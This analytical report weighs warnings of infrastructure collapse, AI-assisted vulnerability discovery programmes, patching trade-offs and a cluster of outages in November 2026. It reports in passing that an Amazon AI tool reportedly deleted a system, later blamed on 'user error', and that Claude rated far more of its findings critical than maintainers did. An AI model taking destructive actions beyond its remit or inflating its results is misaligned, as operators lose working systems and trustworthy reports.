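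Panetta had some good evidence. Two months earlier, a virus called Shamoon had ruined more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company, and he said intruders had already reached the control systems of some American infrastructure. But the loss of office computers at one company is a much smaller failure than trains, water and power failing together. Panetta was urging Congress to pass a security bill, which gave him a reason to describe the worst case. Husick and Turzanski (2012), in *Why “Cyber Pearl Harbor” Won’t Be Like Pearl Harbor At All*, called the warning late and unrealistic.

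Attackers have since carried out parts of the scenario elsewhere. In December 2015, hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. The combined attack on the United States has not happened, but Panetta gave no date or probability, so his supporters can always say it is still to come.

The warnings about Volt Typhoon have better evidence. Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the company and several governments link to the Chinese state. They made its activities public in May 2023. In February 2024, US agencies said the group had been inside some infrastructure operators' networks for at least five years and was preparing to disrupt them in a major crisis or conflict. China denies involvement.

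Investigators have found the intruders in real networks, including those of a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts. That the intruders are preparing an attack is an inference, but a reasonable one, since such a utility has few secrets worth stealing. Years without an attack are little evidence either way, because if the group is waiting for a war, we would expect no attack in peacetime.

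### A repaired fault and an unexpected failure

Log4Shell was a vulnerability in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to keep records. An attacker could type a specially written line into a login box, for example. When Log4j recorded the line, it would fetch a program from the attacker's computer and run it. Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA, called Log4Shell one of the most serious vulnerabilities of her career.

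Organisations around the world rushed to patch the fault in Log4j, and one US government department spent 33,000 hours doing so. In July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, concluded that attackers had used the fault less than many experts had predicted. It knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j. The board found that nobody had authoritative figures on how often attackers had used the fault, so it's hard to tell how much the patching reduced attacks. It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

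The failure at the Canadian telecommunications company Rogers on 8 July 2022 was much worse than any known result of Log4Shell. More than 12 million customers lost service, many for about a day. Debit-card payments failed across the country, and some people could not reach emergency services. Engineers had removed a filter from some routers during an upgrade, and the resulting flood of data overwhelmed the core of the network.

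Rogers originally rated its seven-stage upgrade as high risk. After the earlier stages went well, the company's risk software lowered the rating to low for the sixth stage, which caused the failure. Earlier successes gave CrowdStrike similar false confidence before its faulty 2024 update.

### What the fulfilled warnings had in common

In both the Texas and Windows cases, someone had already demonstrated the weakness, a smaller failure had come first, and identifiable owners had a remedy they did not use.

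Several of the other warnings also had these features, which makes the features less useful than they seem. Anyone could demonstrate Log4Shell with one line of text. Conficker spread because owners hadn't installed a patch that was weeks old. Panetta's speech followed a smaller failure, Shamoon, though that one happened in another country.

Two other features distinguish Texas and WannaCry more clearly. First, many owners put off the remedy and nobody compelled them to act in time, whereas most large organisations treated Log4Shell as an emergency without being forced to. Second, the harm could occur without anyone singling out the victim. Cold weather returns sooner or later, and WannaCry infected hospitals although its makers had not specifically targeted the NHS. By contrast, a "cyber Pearl Harbor" requires an enemy to decide that attacking the United States is worth the retaliation. But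 with only two fulfilled warnings, even these features could be coincidences.

Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on terrorism and cybersecurity, and R. P. Eddy, a former US security official, proposed a more systematic test in *Warnings* (2017). They studied disasters, such as Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident, where people had ignored an expert's warning, then listed signs of a correct but neglected warning under four headings. The table applies some of the main signs to three of the cases.

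| Clarke and Eddy's signs | Texas and WannaCry | L0pht |
|---|---|---|
| Warning: a remedy exists, but the event seems outlandish or has never happened | Remedy existed, but similar events *had* happened | Partial remedies existed, and nobody had taken down the whole internet |
| Decision-makers: nobody is clearly responsible, or other matters take priority | Good fit | Good fit |
| Expert: has proven skill, relies on data, and may be abrasive | Poor fit, since official bodies gave the warnings | Good fit |
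| Critics: dismiss the warning for weak reasons | Few prominent critics | Some experts suspected hyperbole |

L0pht's warning fits these criteria best, but the shutdown it predicted is the only one of the predicted failures that has not happened. The criteria seem more useful for explaining why people ignore a warning than for judging whether it is true. Only the decision-makers' lack of responsibility fits Texas and WannaCry well, and it helps an analyst judge whether anyone will fix the weakness rather than whether the weakness exists.

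Clarke and Eddy also chose their past cases because the experts had turned out to be right. To find out whether a trait such as relying on data is more common in correct warnings, they would need to compare those experts with similar people who were wrong. Clarke may also have had a role in one such warning himself, since Wysopal told Decipher he had heard stories that Clarke suggested the Senate talk to L0pht.

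### Why famous cases give no success rate

Two of the seven warnings came true, one was a false alarm, and four are unresolved, so the final share that came true could be anywhere from two in seven to six in seven. Even if all four proved false and the seven were a random sample, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of such warnings that come true would run from about 4 to 71 per cent.

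However, the sample is far from random. People remember a warning if a disaster followed or if it caused great excitement, and they forget most of the rest. Suppose experts issue 1,000 warnings and 20 come true. If writers later remember half of the correct ones but only one in 50 of the others, their list will contain 10 correct warnings and about 20 wrong ones. About a third of the warnings on the list will have come true, compared with 2 per cent of all the warnings issued.

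The historical record can also make warnings look less accurate than they were. If an engineer reports a fault and the company quietly fixes it, the warning may have been excellent, but nobody writes about it. A list of warnings also leaves out failures that came without one, such as Rogers's. An analyst needs to know both what share of warnings come true and what share of failures someone warned about. A forecaster can raise either share while lowering the other by warning more or less often.

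Calculating a real success rate would require a register of warnings, each entered before anyone knew the outcome. The US National Weather Service has something close to this for tornadoes. It records every warning it issues, and about three-quarters are false alarms.

### Whether false alarms weaken the response

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) used records of US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to test the common fear that people stop responding after too many false alarms. They calculated the share of recent warnings in each area that had been false, then compared casualties from otherwise similar tornadoes. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm share, roughly a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries.

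Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe whether people ignored warnings. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) asked people directly and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. But people's estimates of how many warnings were false had no clear connection with the real figures. If people don't notice that their county has many false alarms, it's less clear why false alarms would change their behaviour.

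Later evidence conflicts with this. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter. People who *thought* more of the warnings were false were more likely to protect themselves. The survey relied on what people said they did, whereas Simmons and Sutter had records of deaths and injuries. False alarms probably do some harm, but the effect is too inconsistent to justify keeping quiet about a serious danger.

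It's uncertain how far this applies to infrastructure. The closest parallel to tornado warnings is the security alerts that a hospital's IT staff receive, because the same people see them repeatedly. Warnings of national collapse are much rarer, and their audience includes ministers and company directors who can ask for the evidence.

A laboratory experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) suggests that including probabilities in warnings can limit the harm from false alarms. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer program. More false alarms made them less willing to follow the advice, but they followed it more often and made better decisions when they also saw the probability of freezing.

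## How much does partial repair reduce the danger?

Texas plant owners did too little about a known weakness, while most large organisations rushed to patch Log4Shell. The repair effort of 2026 falls between the two. Companies are using AI to find tens of thousands of software faults and have fixed some of them. The repair is partial because other faults, known or unknown, remain. How much safer it makes a power grid or a bank depends heavily on which faults are left and what attackers do with them.

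### The repair programmes

The AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with partners including Microsoft, Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase. Anthropic (2026) said its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The plan was for partners to use the model to repair important software before attackers had a similar one. According to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the project began with about 50 partners and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, some of them in power, water and health care.

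OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, gives approved defenders models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports more than 400 vulnerabilities in the core of one popular operating system, all of which could help an intruder gain extra privileges. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for infrastructure operators, local governments, community banks and others. Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026) announced Google's Fairwind on 2 September, open to governments and trusted partners. Kovacs's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026) reports that Fairwind members were the first to get Gemini 4 Argon, which found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide.

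All this has created a lot of work. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that Microsoft fixed a then-record 622 flaws in its July release, and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs Mythos had found. By one count, the number of vulnerabilities made public in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). In September, experts had projected 96,000 for the whole year.

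Finding faults has proved much easier than fixing them. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 findings in open-source software. Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 projects, and the maintainers had patched 629. The security company VulnCheck reports just 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counted only findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas Anthropic's figure of 629 covers all findings for which maintainers have released a patch. Neither figure includes faults that partners such as Microsoft fixed quietly in their own products.

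By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious faults that Anthropic had reported. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about the low number of patches in these first results (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offered three explanations: the reports were recent, some patches came unannounced, and maintainers were overloaded. The first explanation had weakened by November, when some serious reports were more than 90 days old and still not public. The third looks right, since many maintainers are volunteers and several asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that own their code can move much faster. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox.

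### Why a count of faults does not measure danger

Many of the faults in these totals are less serious than they first appear. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the findings both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5 per cent critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used data-transfer program, and curl's maintainers accepted only one.

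Attackers also ignore most real vulnerabilities. So far in 2026, VulnCheck has found evidence of attacks on 1,363 of them, about 1.4 per cent of the number published. The true share is probably higher, since investigators miss some attacks and attackers have had little time to use the newest vulnerabilities. But a vulnerability counts as exploited if anyone has used it in an attack, and very few such attacks come close to causing a mass failure.

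The number of newly exploited vulnerabilities also appears to have risen while the percentage stayed the same. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* gives 495 for the first half of the year, also 1.4 per cent of those published. If VulnCheck counted both periods in the same way, the average rose from about 83 a month in that half to about 190 a month between July and mid-November. Someone could therefore quote the percentage to reassure the public or the monthly rate to alarm it.

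A count of repairs can be just as misleading. Suppose a country's infrastructure has 1,000 faults, but only ten of them could cause a mass failure, each with a 10 per cent chance per year. The chance of at least one mass failure is then about 65 per cent a year. If engineers fixed the other 990, they would have repaired 99 per cent of the faults without reducing that risk. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises security teams to decide which faults to fix first by whether attackers are using them, whether attackers can reach the affected system, and how much the business depends on it.

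### The arithmetic of partial repair

Even if all the faults are equally dangerous, repairing most of them may achieve a lot or almost nothing. If there are *n* faults, each with an independent chance *p* of causing a mass failure within a year, then

P(at least one mass failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The inputs in the table are purely illustrative, as nobody knows the real ones.

| Situation | Faults | Yearly chance for each | Yearly risk |
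|---|---|---|---|
| Before repairs | 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 90% repaired, attackers do not adapt | 100 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 90% repaired, attackers concentrate on the rest | 100 | 1% | 63% |

The repairs carry some risk too. If each of the 900 patches has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a mass outage, the chance that at least one will is about 9 per cent. Combined with the 10 per cent risk from the remaining faults, the total is about 17 per cent. In this example, the repairs are still well worth making if attackers do not adapt. If attackers concentrate on the remaining faults, the total is about 67 per cent, slightly worse than before the repairs.

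The most important assumption is how much the danger from each remaining fault rises after the repairs. If it triples, the yearly risk is 26 per cent, and if it rises fivefold, the yearly risk is 39 per cent. For accidents it should not rise, because a misconfigured pump controller does not become more likely to fail when engineers fix the one next to it. For attacks it depends on what limited the attackers before the repairs. A gang with enough staff for only a few dozen attacks a year, and plenty of faults to choose from, can move on to another fault, while a gang that had only one way into a power company may have to give up.

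AI complicates this by reducing the labour an attack requires. Suppose attackers could already try all 1,000 faults thoroughly, so that each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a mass failure. The risk before repairs would be almost 100 per cent, and fixing 90 per cent of the faults would lower it to 63 per cent. The repairs would be useful even though the remaining risk was the same as in the table's last row. The level of risk after a repair campaign is therefore weak evidence of whether the campaign worked.

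Nobody knows how many faults remain, but the overlap between separate searches can be used to estimate the number. If two teams search the same program and find *a* and *b* faults, with *m* in common, the total is roughly *a* × *b* / *m*. Suppose each team finds 100. If 50 are the same, the program has about 200 faults and the teams have missed about 50. If only 5 are the same, it has about 2,000 and they have missed about 1,800. In the second case, attackers who run their own search will mostly find faults that the defenders have not seen.

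Overlap seems to be growing. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic reports that different searchers are increasingly finding the same vulnerabilities. Duplicates in its ledger rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, though infrequent updates to the ledger may explain part of that jump. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that defenders are fixing many of the faults that attackers would find. But the formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every fault is equally easy to find. Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so two of them may both find the easy faults and miss the hard ones, which would make the estimate of remaining faults too low.

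### The gap between a patch and its installation

A patch protects nobody until someone installs it. First, a hospital may have to learn that the patch exists, work out which machines need it, test it, and find a time when they can be offline. The median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days in the latest annual data breach study by the telecommunications company Verizon, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*.

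Attackers can use that time to study the patch. Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes a vulnerability in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that an AI agent found without human help. Google's researchers saw one group of attackers using the vulnerability within four days of its publication, and five more groups within seven days.

How quickly attackers usually move is hard to establish. Attar and Habib write that attackers now take 11 days on average to exploit a vulnerability once it is public, down from a month. Nicole Perlroth, a journalist who covers cybersecurity, gives a figure of minus seven days. An average can be negative only if it includes zero-days, which attackers use before a patch exists. Attar and Habib probably left zero-days out, because they give their figure while discussing attacks that follow a patch.

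Both figures could describe the same attacks. Suppose attackers first use two vulnerabilities 60 and 8 days before their patches, and three others 3, 10 and 20 days after theirs. The average time from patch to first use is minus 7 days for all five vulnerabilities and 11 days for the three used after their patches. The median for all five is 3 days.

Two security companies use other definitions. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* measures the time from a vulnerability's publication to the first known attack. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* measures the time from publication until the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the vulnerability as exploited.

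| Source | Event that ends the interval | Figure | Zero-days included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attar and Habib | Exploitation | Average fell from a month to 11 days | Probably not |
| Perlroth | Exploitation | Minus 7 days | Yes |
| VulnCheck | First known exploitation | Median fell from 120 to 80 days | Yes |
| Rapid7 | Listing by CISA | Median fell from 8.5 to 5 days, average from 61 to 28.5 | Unclear |

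VulnCheck's median is much longer than the others, perhaps because it includes old vulnerabilities that attackers began exploiting only years later. The three sources that give a trend all show attackers getting faster, which is better evidence than any single figure.

The 11-day figure and the minus-seven figure also imply different remedies. If attackers need 11 days after a patch and the median organisation needs 43, installing patches faster would prevent many attacks, although the two numbers come from different sets of faults. Faster installation does nothing against a zero-day until a patch exists, so defenders have to rely on other measures until then, such as keeping equipment off the internet, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and keeping good enough records to notice an intruder. VulnCheck found that attackers had used 23 per cent of the exploited vulnerabilities on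 or before the day of publication, down from 29 per cent in 2025. Most known exploitation therefore still begins after publication, when a quick response can help.

### Equipment that cannot be patched quickly

Faster patching is a poor remedy for much of the equipment in critical infrastructure. A controller in a power station may run for a year or more between planned shutdowns. Engineers may need the manufacturer's approval before they change anything, and some manufacturers no longer exist. If the fault lies in a shared technical standard, every supplier has to make compatible changes, or the devices may stop communicating with each other.

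Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its new disclosure rules. Researchers who find a vulnerability usually give the supplier a set time to fix it before they publish. From January 2027, Anthropic will cut that time from 90 days to 30 for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for others, because it no longer expects a vulnerability to stay secret for 90 days. It will agree separate timetables for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

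These deadlines apply to the supplier that writes the patch. A water company that has to install it may need much longer. Anthropic will also publish the full technical details 30 days after a patch appears, instead of 45. An organisation that takes the median 43 days to install a patch would have finished just before publication under the old rule, but will now be exposed for about two weeks after it. Earlier publication may help less skilled attackers a lot, though it adds little for those who can work out the fault from the patch.

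### Speed against testing

Testing a patch before installing it can catch mistakes that could cause an outage, but longer testing also leaves the system exposed to attack for longer. Officials and security experts blame hurried patches for some of the November outages.

How long to test a patch before installing it depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose an untested patch has a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious outage, each day of testing halves that chance, and each day without the patch brings a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious attack. Installing at once carries a 2 per cent risk, and waiting two weeks carries 1.4 per cent. The best choice is to wait four days, which carries about 0.5 per cent. If attacks are ten times as likely, the best delay is only about half a day, and waiting two weeks carries a risk of about 14 per cent.

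A company that installs every patch at the same speed will therefore be too slow with some and too hasty with others. CISA issued a directive in June 2026 that sets deadlines for US federal agencies according to four considerations:

- whether the system is reachable from the internet
- whether attackers are already using the fault
- whether they could automate the whole attack
- whether they would gain partial or full control

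In the worst case, agencies have three days to fix the fault and must also check whether someone has already broken in. This rations engineers' time sensibly, but the second consideration depends on someone having noticed an attack, so it may come too late for the first victims.

Companies can avoid part of the trade-off with a *staged release*, in which they send an update to a small group of machines first and to the rest only if those keep working. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty rule to 1 per cent of computers in July 2024 and checked them before continuing, it might have crashed about 80,000 machines instead of more than 8 million. The stages can be weeks apart, or hours apart in an emergency.

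Staged release has two drawbacks. The machines updated last stay vulnerable while attackers study the patch, so a supplier has to hurry the later stages if attacks have already begun. The early stages also reveal only the faults that appear under the conditions at the time. Earlier successes misled both CrowdStrike and Rogers in this way.

*Rollback* means returning to the previous version when an update goes wrong. It is often the fastest fix, provided the machine still runs well enough to accept the old version. CrowdStrike withdrew its rule quickly, but many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Rollback can also fail if the new version has already converted data into a form that the old version cannot read. Even when it works, it restores any vulnerability the update fixed. A power company should therefore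 rehearse rollback and have a way to protect the system while the old version runs.

### Whether AI favours defenders or attackers

Optimists point out that restricted programmes let defenders search their own code with the best models before attackers had them, and that defenders can fix new software before anyone uses it. Francis deSouza of Google Cloud expects that code will eventually be harder to exploit than ever, though only after a "critical window of risk" (deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*). According to Hendrix and Faler, Linux creator Linus Torvalds saw signs in November that the surge in patches had peaked.

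In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was helping research more than attacks for now. VulnCheck had found evidence of attacks on only 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI tools, or 1.3 per cent. That is almost the same as the overall share, which suggests that AI-discovered faults are about as attractive to attackers as other published ones. We can learn little from this figure about faults that attackers find with AI and keep secret. Google has identified one such case, a zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI and planned to use widely. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* adds that the company's discovery may have prevented the attack.

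Attar and Habib, whose firm puts the chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year at one in three, argue that attackers have the advantage because defenders have to fix every dangerous fault to stop an attacker who needs only one. They say defenders had a one-time head start, which began to run out when capable open-source models appeared in the summer of 2026. They also think that attackers are at an earlier stage of learning to use AI and so have more room to improve. Programmers are also using AI to write so much new code that the number of faults may grow even if each line is slightly safer.

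One fault is usually not enough for an attacker to cause a mass failure. It may let an intruder into a company's email, but the intruder still has to reach the control systems, avoid detection and do damage that operators cannot quickly undo. Defenders have another chance to stop the attack at each of these steps. One fault comes closer to being enough when it is in a component that thousands of organisations share, because it can let an attacker into all of them.

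The evidence on zero-days is mixed. Attar and Habib of Bridgewater say that the number in use has roughly doubled since the first capable open-source models came out. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, but they attributed the increase to faster use of high-risk faults "rather than a flood of new zero-days". The two findings may be compatible, because Google's count ended in August and Attar and Habib were writing in November. On Google's figures, exploitation grew more slowly than disclosure. The average number of vulnerabilities exploited each month was about two-thirds higher than in 2025, while the number disclosed each month doubled between January and August.

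Over the next few years, AI will probably help defenders most where one company writes the software, can test it quickly and can update nearly every copy within days, as with web browsers and phones. Attackers probably have the advantage against organisations that need weeks or months to install a patch, including many hospitals, water companies and power stations. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, warned in November that there would not be enough time to patch critical infrastructure before a coming "tsunami" of vulnerabilities, according to Hendrix and Faler. His employer sells tools for finding and fixing faults, but the median of 43 days to install a patch gives his warning some independent support. Better fault-finding alone will not shorten that delay, because operators also need more staff, spare equipment so they can take a machine out of service, and a way to keep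 the water running by hand while they install the patch.

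## What do the outages of November 2026 show?

Seven well-known organisations had outages within six days in mid-November 2026, while companies were installing far more security patches than usual. If hurried patching caused the outages, they were an example of AI-linked failure. Old equipment or bad luck could also explain them, and many people on social media suspected an attack.

### Seven outages in six days

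The table combines the official explanations with figures from *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026), *AI* (Parekh, 2026), and *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026). The reports are complaints that people in the United States sent to Downdetector.

| Date | Organisation | Duration | Scale | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Nov | Microsoft | Almost 24 hours | Email in more than 70 countries; 3.9 million reports | Hidden Windows defect, exposed by maintenance and heavy traffic |
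| 13 Nov | FAA | 4¾ hours | All US departures | Bad installation of a router |
| 13 Nov | Workday (personnel software) | Unclear | Unclear | Not a hack; otherwise unclear |
| 16 Nov | Chase (bank) | Hours | 90,000 reports | Software bug in its own hardware systems |
| 16 Nov | United Airlines | 30 to 60 minutes | Fewer than 150 flights | Technical fault |
| 17 Nov | National Security Agency (NSA) | Unclear | Its classified internal network | Patches that stopped systems restarting |
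| 17 Nov | Apple | Unclear | 81,000 reports | Faulty internal update |

Microsoft's outage was by far the largest. Deutscher puts the number of users without email at 450 million. Microsoft said the defect existed only in the configuration its email service used, and made servers stop responding under heavy load. The service then automatically redistributed traffic, which presumably put more load on the servers that still worked, much as each failed power line in Ohio in 2003 put more load on the remaining lines. Recovery was gradual, and *Microsoft 365 Outage* (Millward, 2026) reports that more than 30 hours after the investigation began, the company was still checking a backlog of messages and had not declared the problem solved.

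The sources differ on the Chase and United outages. For Chase, Lichtenberg gives nearly 5,000 reports, which is probably a count at one moment, while Gioino gives 90,000, which looks like a total. For United, Deutscher describes a failure of several applications that pilots use. *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* (Whittaker, 2026) describes the loss of a tool for calculating the weight of departing aircraft. These two accounts are consistent, but Parekh attributes the delays to equipment tied to the FAA's old network.

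### How one router stopped the country's flights

On 1 December, FAA head Bryan Bedford gave Congress his account of the ground stop. NPR reports that the trouble began on 21 October, when a technician from the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. The technician returned on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre-optic line prevented the router from being configured properly. He forced the change through, which set off what Bedford called a "firestorm" of signals on a backup copper line. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that Bedford called the "bad installation" the preliminary root cause.

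The router made roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which destabilised older equipment. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the problem reached 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports. It began at about 3:30 p.m. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked El Dorado and a second site, in Amarillo, Texas, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m.

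L3Harris said two types of router were incompatible and that it had asked the manufacturer for a software change. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new router, said the router had worked as the installer configured it. All three accounts could be true. The faulty line could have made the installation go wrong, and the incompatibility could have turned one bad installation into a flood. The findings may still change, because the Department of Transportation has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026).

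Officials told Funk (2026, *FAA leader to face Congress*) that engineers had installed the same kind of device across the network at least 68 times without problems. That record is less reassuring than it sounds, because even if each installation had a 1 per cent chance of causing a flood, 68 in a row would go smoothly about half the time. A smaller failure of a similar kind had happened in 2009. Hanson reports that a technician from Harris, which later became part of L3Harris, misconfigured a router and caused an FAA outage that delayed 820 flights.

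News reports put the number of flights affected at anything from 10,000 to 20,000, largely because they counted different things:

- Konkel (2026), in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop*, gives more than 10,000 *delays* on the Friday.
- The FAA counted 12,462 *cancellations* in an account dated 15 November, but cautioned that the ground stop had not directly caused all of them.
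- Parekh gives more than 18,000 cancellations over three days.
- Richardson (2026), in *FAA halting installation of new routers*, gives nearly 20,000 cancellations, perhaps over a slightly longer period.

The FAA's figure is the best documented, but it may leave out later cancellations. A fair summary is that airlines delayed more than 10,000 flights on the day and cancelled between 12,000 and 20,000 over several days, including some they would have cancelled anyway.

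### Four explanations

| Explanation | What we would expect if it were true | Outages that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Traces of intruders | None known |
| Hurried patching of faults that AI found | Failures soon after security updates, and more of them as patches multiply | NSA; possibly Chase and Apple |
| Old equipment and neglect | Failures where old systems are in use or engineers are replacing them | FAA; possibly United |
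| Coincidence | Unrelated causes, and a number of outages that chance often produces | The week as a whole |

US officials rejected the explanation that an attack caused the outages. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" of hostile action, and Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, was almost certain there had been no cyberattack. The AI critic Gary Marcus left the possibility open. In *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting* (Marcus, 2026), he argued that AI was partly responsible for the rise in security and infrastructure problems, through badly checked AI-written code, uncontrolled AI agents and attackers who use AI. He said nobody really knew how much of the trouble came from malice and how much from incompetence.

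Marcus also called his earlier prediction of the largest cyberattack in history "largely correct", though he conceded that the year was slightly wrong. That is far too generous, because nobody had shown that any of the seven outages was an attack. He also cited a report that hackers had put malicious code into the websites of 178 organisations, but the report described an attempt to steal card details and cryptocurrency, which is a different kind of harm from an outage.

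Marcus told Lichtenberg that he doubted the companies were being fully candid. His suspicion is reasonable, given that Amazon blamed "user error" after its AI tool reportedly deleted a system, but it is less convincing for the ground stop. The FAA, L3Harris and Hewlett Packard Enterprise all had reason to blame someone or something else, and the FBI helped to test the routers, according to *FAA ground stop* (Kite, 2026). None of them has blamed an attacker or an AI system.

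Mark Warner, a US senator, blamed the outages on organisations racing to patch flaws found by AI tools. The best evidence for this comes from the NSA outage. In October, AI tools had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said patching afterwards had caused "some of these systems to not come back up", and that this was what happened at the NSA.

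Clayton also suggested that large-scale patching caused the other outages, which goes too far. L3Harris was replacing copper wire with fibre in El Dorado as part of a modernisation programme. Microsoft said a hidden defect had entered its software in July. A security update could have introduced it, but a defect that did no visible harm for months is poor evidence of a rush to patch in November.

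The Chase and Apple outages are harder to judge. An FBI official traced the Chase outage to software the bank had released earlier that day, and Apple blamed an internal update, but either could have been an ordinary change unrelated to security. Bank executives and NSA sources reportedly told Congress in private that rushed patches were responsible. The report of this in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) comes from a Washington Sun article, so the many stories that repeat it should not count as separate confirmation. Banks also have a reason to prefer this explanation, since breaking a system while defending it sounds better than breaking it through carelessness.

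**Old equipment and neglect.** Whittaker, a cybersecurity journalist, blames decades of underinvestment and the loss of experienced staff through layoffs. Bedford similarly told Congress that air traffic control had been "broken for 25 years". The ground stop fits this explanation well, because old equipment could not cope with the flood. But Bedford had a reason to emphasise the equipment, because he was defending a $50 billion request to modernise the system, $20 billion more than the administration had sought days before the ground stop. He did admit, though, that the FAA also needed to supervise its contractor better.

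Mullin's view overlaps with several of these explanations. On television he repeated a contact's theory about superintelligence, but he also called the incidents "all individually unrelated". He later said that people were putting new technology on top of very old computer systems and overwhelming them. That description fits the ground stop fairly well, although the new technology in that case was a router rather than an AI system.

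The timing of the outages may have been a coincidence. Mark Giles, research director at Ookla, Downdetector's parent company, saw nothing that linked them. "You always wait for a bus and then they come all at once," he told Gioino. Whittaker did not know whether there had been more outages than usual, but thought that one big failure makes journalists and the public notice the next. He writes that a longer Microsoft outage in September got much less attention.

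Coincidence is compatible with the patching and old-equipment explanations. A bad patch may have brought down the NSA's network and old equipment may have worsened the ground stop, with the two events falling in the same week by chance. Coincidence conflicts only with the claim that something had made outages more frequent.

At least five of the seven outages followed a recent change. Microsoft had taken servers out of use for maintenance and moved traffic, L3Harris had installed a router, Chase had released software, Apple had updated its systems, and the NSA had installed patches. But changes are a common cause of outages at any time. To show that AI-driven patching caused the week's outages, investigators would need to establish that the changes were security fixes, that AI had found the faults, and that engineers would have tested the fixes longer in a normal month. So far, public evidence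 for the first two exists only in the NSA's case.

### Could chance produce such a week?

Downdetector counts an outage as large if one company draws more than 50,000 US reports in a day. On average it sees slightly more than one a week, but it counted four that week. If large outages happen independently at a steady average of *m* per week, the chance of exactly *k* in a given week is

P(*k*) = e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

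This is the Poisson distribution. If we take *m* to be 1.2, the chance of four or more in a week is about 3.4 per cent. Over 52 weeks, we should expect about 1.8 such weeks, and the chance of at least one is about 83 per cent. The yearly figure is the fairer test, because people asked about coincidence only after a bad week had caught their attention.

The answer depends somewhat on the inputs. If *m* is 1.1, we should expect 1.3 such weeks a year, and if it is 1.5, about 3.4. The count of four is slightly doubtful if it includes the ground stop, since people mostly use Downdetector to complain about apps and websites. Without the ground stop the count is three, and we should expect about six weeks a year with three or more large outages.

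Outages also probably cluster somewhat, even in normal times. If they were independent, an average of only 0.4 weeks a year would have five or more, yet both Christmas week and a week in June did. The chance of two or more such weeks in a year would be about 6 per cent. Outages might cluster because people use some services more heavily at Christmas, or because several companies rely on the same supplier. Clustering makes a week with four large outages even less surprising.

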